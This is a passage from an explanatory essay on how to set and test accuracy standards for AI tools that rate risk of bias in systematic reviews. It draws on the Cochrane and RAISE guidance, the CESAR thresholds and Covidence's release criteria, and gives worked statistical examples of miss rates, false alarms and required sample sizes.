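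The comparison can also favour the model. If two people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, 15.3% of flawed trials are missed by both. A model whose errors are unrelated to the first reviewer's could miss 51% of flawed trials and still protect the review as well as the second person would. Matching a human's individual accuracy is therefore neither sufficient nor always necessary for a model to replace a second reviewer. Researchers should measure how many flaws the person and the model both miss.

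### Predicting exaggeration and preserving conclusions

Appraisal is meant to identify results that are probably wrong, so a model could be judged by whether the trials it flags report exaggerated effects. This is the most attractive standard in principle, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the trials. It could also show that a model is *better* than people, if its ratings separated exaggerated results from sound ones more clearly than human ratings of the same trials did.

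Trial results also vary for many other reasons, which makes the effect of flaws hard to detect. Suppose results are spread around the true effect with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and flawed trials exaggerate the odds ratio by 10%. Even with perfect ratings, researchers would need about 700 trials, half of them flawed, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With ratings as accurate as those of the human reviewers in the example, the measured difference between the two groups would shrink to 46% of its true size, and researchers would need about 3,300 trials.

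Such a test can also penalise a correct rating. MetaBLIND found no average effect of blinding, so a model that correctly identified every unblinded trial might appear to have no predictive value. A model could also pass without appraising anything, for instance by marking down all small trials or by recalling that a later study contradicted the result. Checking ratings against whether a larger trial later confirms the result has similar problems, since a sound trial can fail to replicate by chance or because the later patients were different. These tests are better suited to comparing assessors across a large collection of trials than to approving a model for one review.

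The remaining option is to check whether the review would reach the same conclusion with the model's ratings. An advantage is that this ignores harmless errors. CESAR, Cochrane's study of AI tools, takes a similar approach to data extraction. Gartlehner describes three classes: major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected; moderate errors, which would not; and inconsequential differences.

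Preserving a review's conclusion is a weak test by itself. If every trial in the review points the same way, even random ratings will leave the pooled result largely unchanged. The original conclusion may also be wrong, in which case a better model *should* change it. And estimating the risk of a changed conclusion precisely takes many reviews. If no conclusion changed in 15 reviews, the true rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

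### What review organisations ask for

The survey that Cochrane publicised ran from 3 June to 2 July 2025 and drew 92 responses. Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, presented the results. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025) reports a figure of 90% for risk-of-bias assessment with AI. Respondents supported using AI if its errors did not affect a review's findings or conclusions.

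The 90% figure is hard to apply. The results don't tie it to a particular measure, such as sensitivity or overall accuracy, and they include no equivalent figure for people working without AI. Flemyng also reports that some respondents found the questions confusing. If 90% means agreeing with a human reference, a perfect assessor would fail when compared with one reviewer from the example (77%) or a panel of three (86%).

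Official policies set no numerical standard. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all produce or support systematic reviews, jointly published *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). It makes a review's authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and a person must oversee it. They must also declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, explicitly including risk-of-bias ratings, and should give the tool's version and the date of use.

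The statement builds on guidance called RAISE, short for Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis. The third of its three papers, RAISE 3, sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, lists along with what authors have to report. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises the April 2026 version of the categories roughly as follows:

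| Category | What the team may do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, taking its limitations into account |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it |
| Validation within the review required | Skip full checking only if a test within the review finds the output adequate |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Use the output as a starting point or an addition to normal methods |
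| Not acceptable | Do not rely on the output |

In their slides *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair place quality assessment in the category that requires validation within the review. James Thomas is one of RAISE's lead authors. They warn that the reference ratings needed for this validation take a long time to obtain and that a model may already have been exposed to the test data.

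Nested Knowledge's summary of the entry on critical appraisal adds that low agreement between human raters makes good reference data hard to assemble. It reports that detailed prompts show early promise, particularly if they explain how to handle incomplete information, but that the risk of fabricated output is high. According to the summary, RAISE recommends that language models remain a *supplement* to human appraisal. Nested Knowledge, which sells an appraisal tool, gives users looser advice: experts should either check all the output or validate the tool as adequate. A team following that advice could stop checking after a successful test, whereas a team using the tool as a supplement would still do its own appraisal.

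RAISE also does not define "adequate". Thomas and Hair acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold, as does Flemyng. The most concrete numbers come from CESAR, which does not test risk-of-bias appraisal. For screening, its researchers will drop a tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80% or the upper end of the confidence interval is below 95%. The limits for specificity, which apply only to full-text screening, are 50% and 60%. The sensitivity limits are higher because wrongly excluding a study matters more than reading an unnecessary one. Flemyng's table also revises the sensitivity limits for data extraction from 90% and 98% to 92% and 97%.

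Gartlehner explains that the researchers took the lower figure from the 25th percentile of survey respondents' expectations and the higher one from the 75th. The limits therefore reflect what people hope for, not the harm that errors cause. The limit on major extraction errors also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, a tool fails if its error rate is above 3% or the upper end of the interval is above 2%, which makes the 3% rule redundant. The researchers probably meant the lower end, since that is the optimistic estimate for an error rate.

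Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* describes how the software company decides which AI features to release. It sets the required performance according to how much damage an error could do and how closely a person oversees the output. It required precision and recall (also called sensitivity) of 80% to 85% for suggesting who sponsored a study, where a reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. It required 98% recall for automatically excluding studies. The tool averaged 98.6%, but recall in individual reviews ranged from 65.7% to 100%, so Covidence did not release it. The average alone would not have shown that the errors were concentrated in a few reviews.

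### Whether human accuracy is enough

One reason to demand more of AI than of human reviewers is that every team using a model can end up with the same mistakes. Human accuracy is also a poor target if reviewers miss 30% of flawed trials.

Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, point out that an AI tool cannot be accountable for its errors, so the human authors must be. This is a better argument for requiring a named person to approve each rating and a record that lets others trace it than for setting a higher accuracy standard. It is a weak argument for higher accuracy because even a very accurate model can't be held accountable for the mistakes it makes.

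The best argument against a higher standard is that rejecting a model leaves existing human errors in place, along with delays that can keep useful treatments from patients. In rapid reviews, which use shortened methods, one person often does tasks that two people do in a full review. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. A model that is worse than a human could still catch some of those studies. Gartlehner and colleagues encourage this use but oppose full automation of any step.

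A standard above the human level is also difficult to verify. If researchers measure a model only by its agreement with people, any improvement on human judgement will look like an error.

The right standard depends mostly on what the model replaces. If a person has already rated a trial and the model only suggests a second look, it can be less accurate than a human and still help, provided that it catches some errors the person missed and doesn't waste too much time. If it replaces the second reviewer, the person and the model together should miss no more flaws than two humans would. If its rating stands without an independent human one, it should meet a stricter limit than a single reviewer, because one model can repeat the same errors across many reviews. The stricter limit should also apply when many teams adopt one model, even if each team checks its output, because people who see a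 draft first may let the same errors through.

### Separate limits for missed flaws and false alarms

A model can meet a single accuracy target despite missing serious flaws if it correctly passes enough sound trials. Separate limits on missed flaws and on sound trials wrongly flagged prevent this, and a team can set each limit based on the harm that error would do.

Take the earlier example of a useless treatment, where reviewers who excluded high-risk trials reported a false benefit if at least three of the four flawed trials got through. If the model misses each flawed trial with probability *m*, and the misses are unrelated, the chance of this is

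4*m*³(1 − *m*) + *m*⁴

At a miss rate of 30%, the chance is 8.4%. At 15%, it is 1.2%, which a team might accept.

False alarms matter more for reviewers who use GRADE, because these reviewers pool all ten trials if the model flags the four flawed trials and at least three of the six sound ones. This happens about 10% of the time when the false-alarm rate is 20%. A team might tolerate that because the reviewers would also lower their certainty, which gives readers some warning. A tool for both kinds of team could therefore have limits of 15% for missed high-risk trials and 20% for false alarms. For a cheap, safe treatment of a deadly disease, a team might want a stricter limit on false alarms.

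The sample has to be large enough to show that the model is within each limit, and not just that its estimated error rate is. Suppose that the model really misses 5% of high-risk trials and wrongly flags 10% of the others:

| | Missed high-risk trials | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 15% | 20% |
| Trials in the test | 60 high-risk | 140 others |
| Model passes with at most | 4 misses | 19 false alarms |
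| Chance that a model exactly at the limit passes | 4% | 3% |
| Chance that this model passes | 82% | 93% |

The test needs 200 trials if 30% are high risk, and the model has about a 75% chance of passing both parts. If only 10% were high risk, researchers would need 600 trials to find 60 high-risk ones, unless they deliberately included more trials that looked suspicious. Most published tests are far too small for this. Nyrhi and colleagues had only 20 high-risk trials in their RoB 2 sample, so a model would have to catch every one to show that it misses fewer than 15%.

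These numbers assume that the reference is correct. Measured against the majority vote of the three reviewers in the earlier example, even a perfect assessor would appear to miss 24% of high-risk trials and would fail. Researchers can use a better reference, correct the result for the panel's estimated errors, or have another person rate the same trials for comparison. That person would appear to miss 42%, so the perfect assessor would still do clearly better.

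The same calculation shows why it is hard to validate an appraisal tool within a single review. A review of 20 trials might contain six that are high risk. If the model catches all six, its true miss rate could still be as high as 39%. The reviewers also have to appraise all 20 trials themselves to identify those six, so the model saves them no work. Researchers therefore have to combine trials from many reviews, and report results by topic as well as overall, because a good average can hide a failure in one field. They have to repeat the validation when the model or prompt changes. They can reuse the reference ratings if they keep them private, because a new model may have been trained on published ones.
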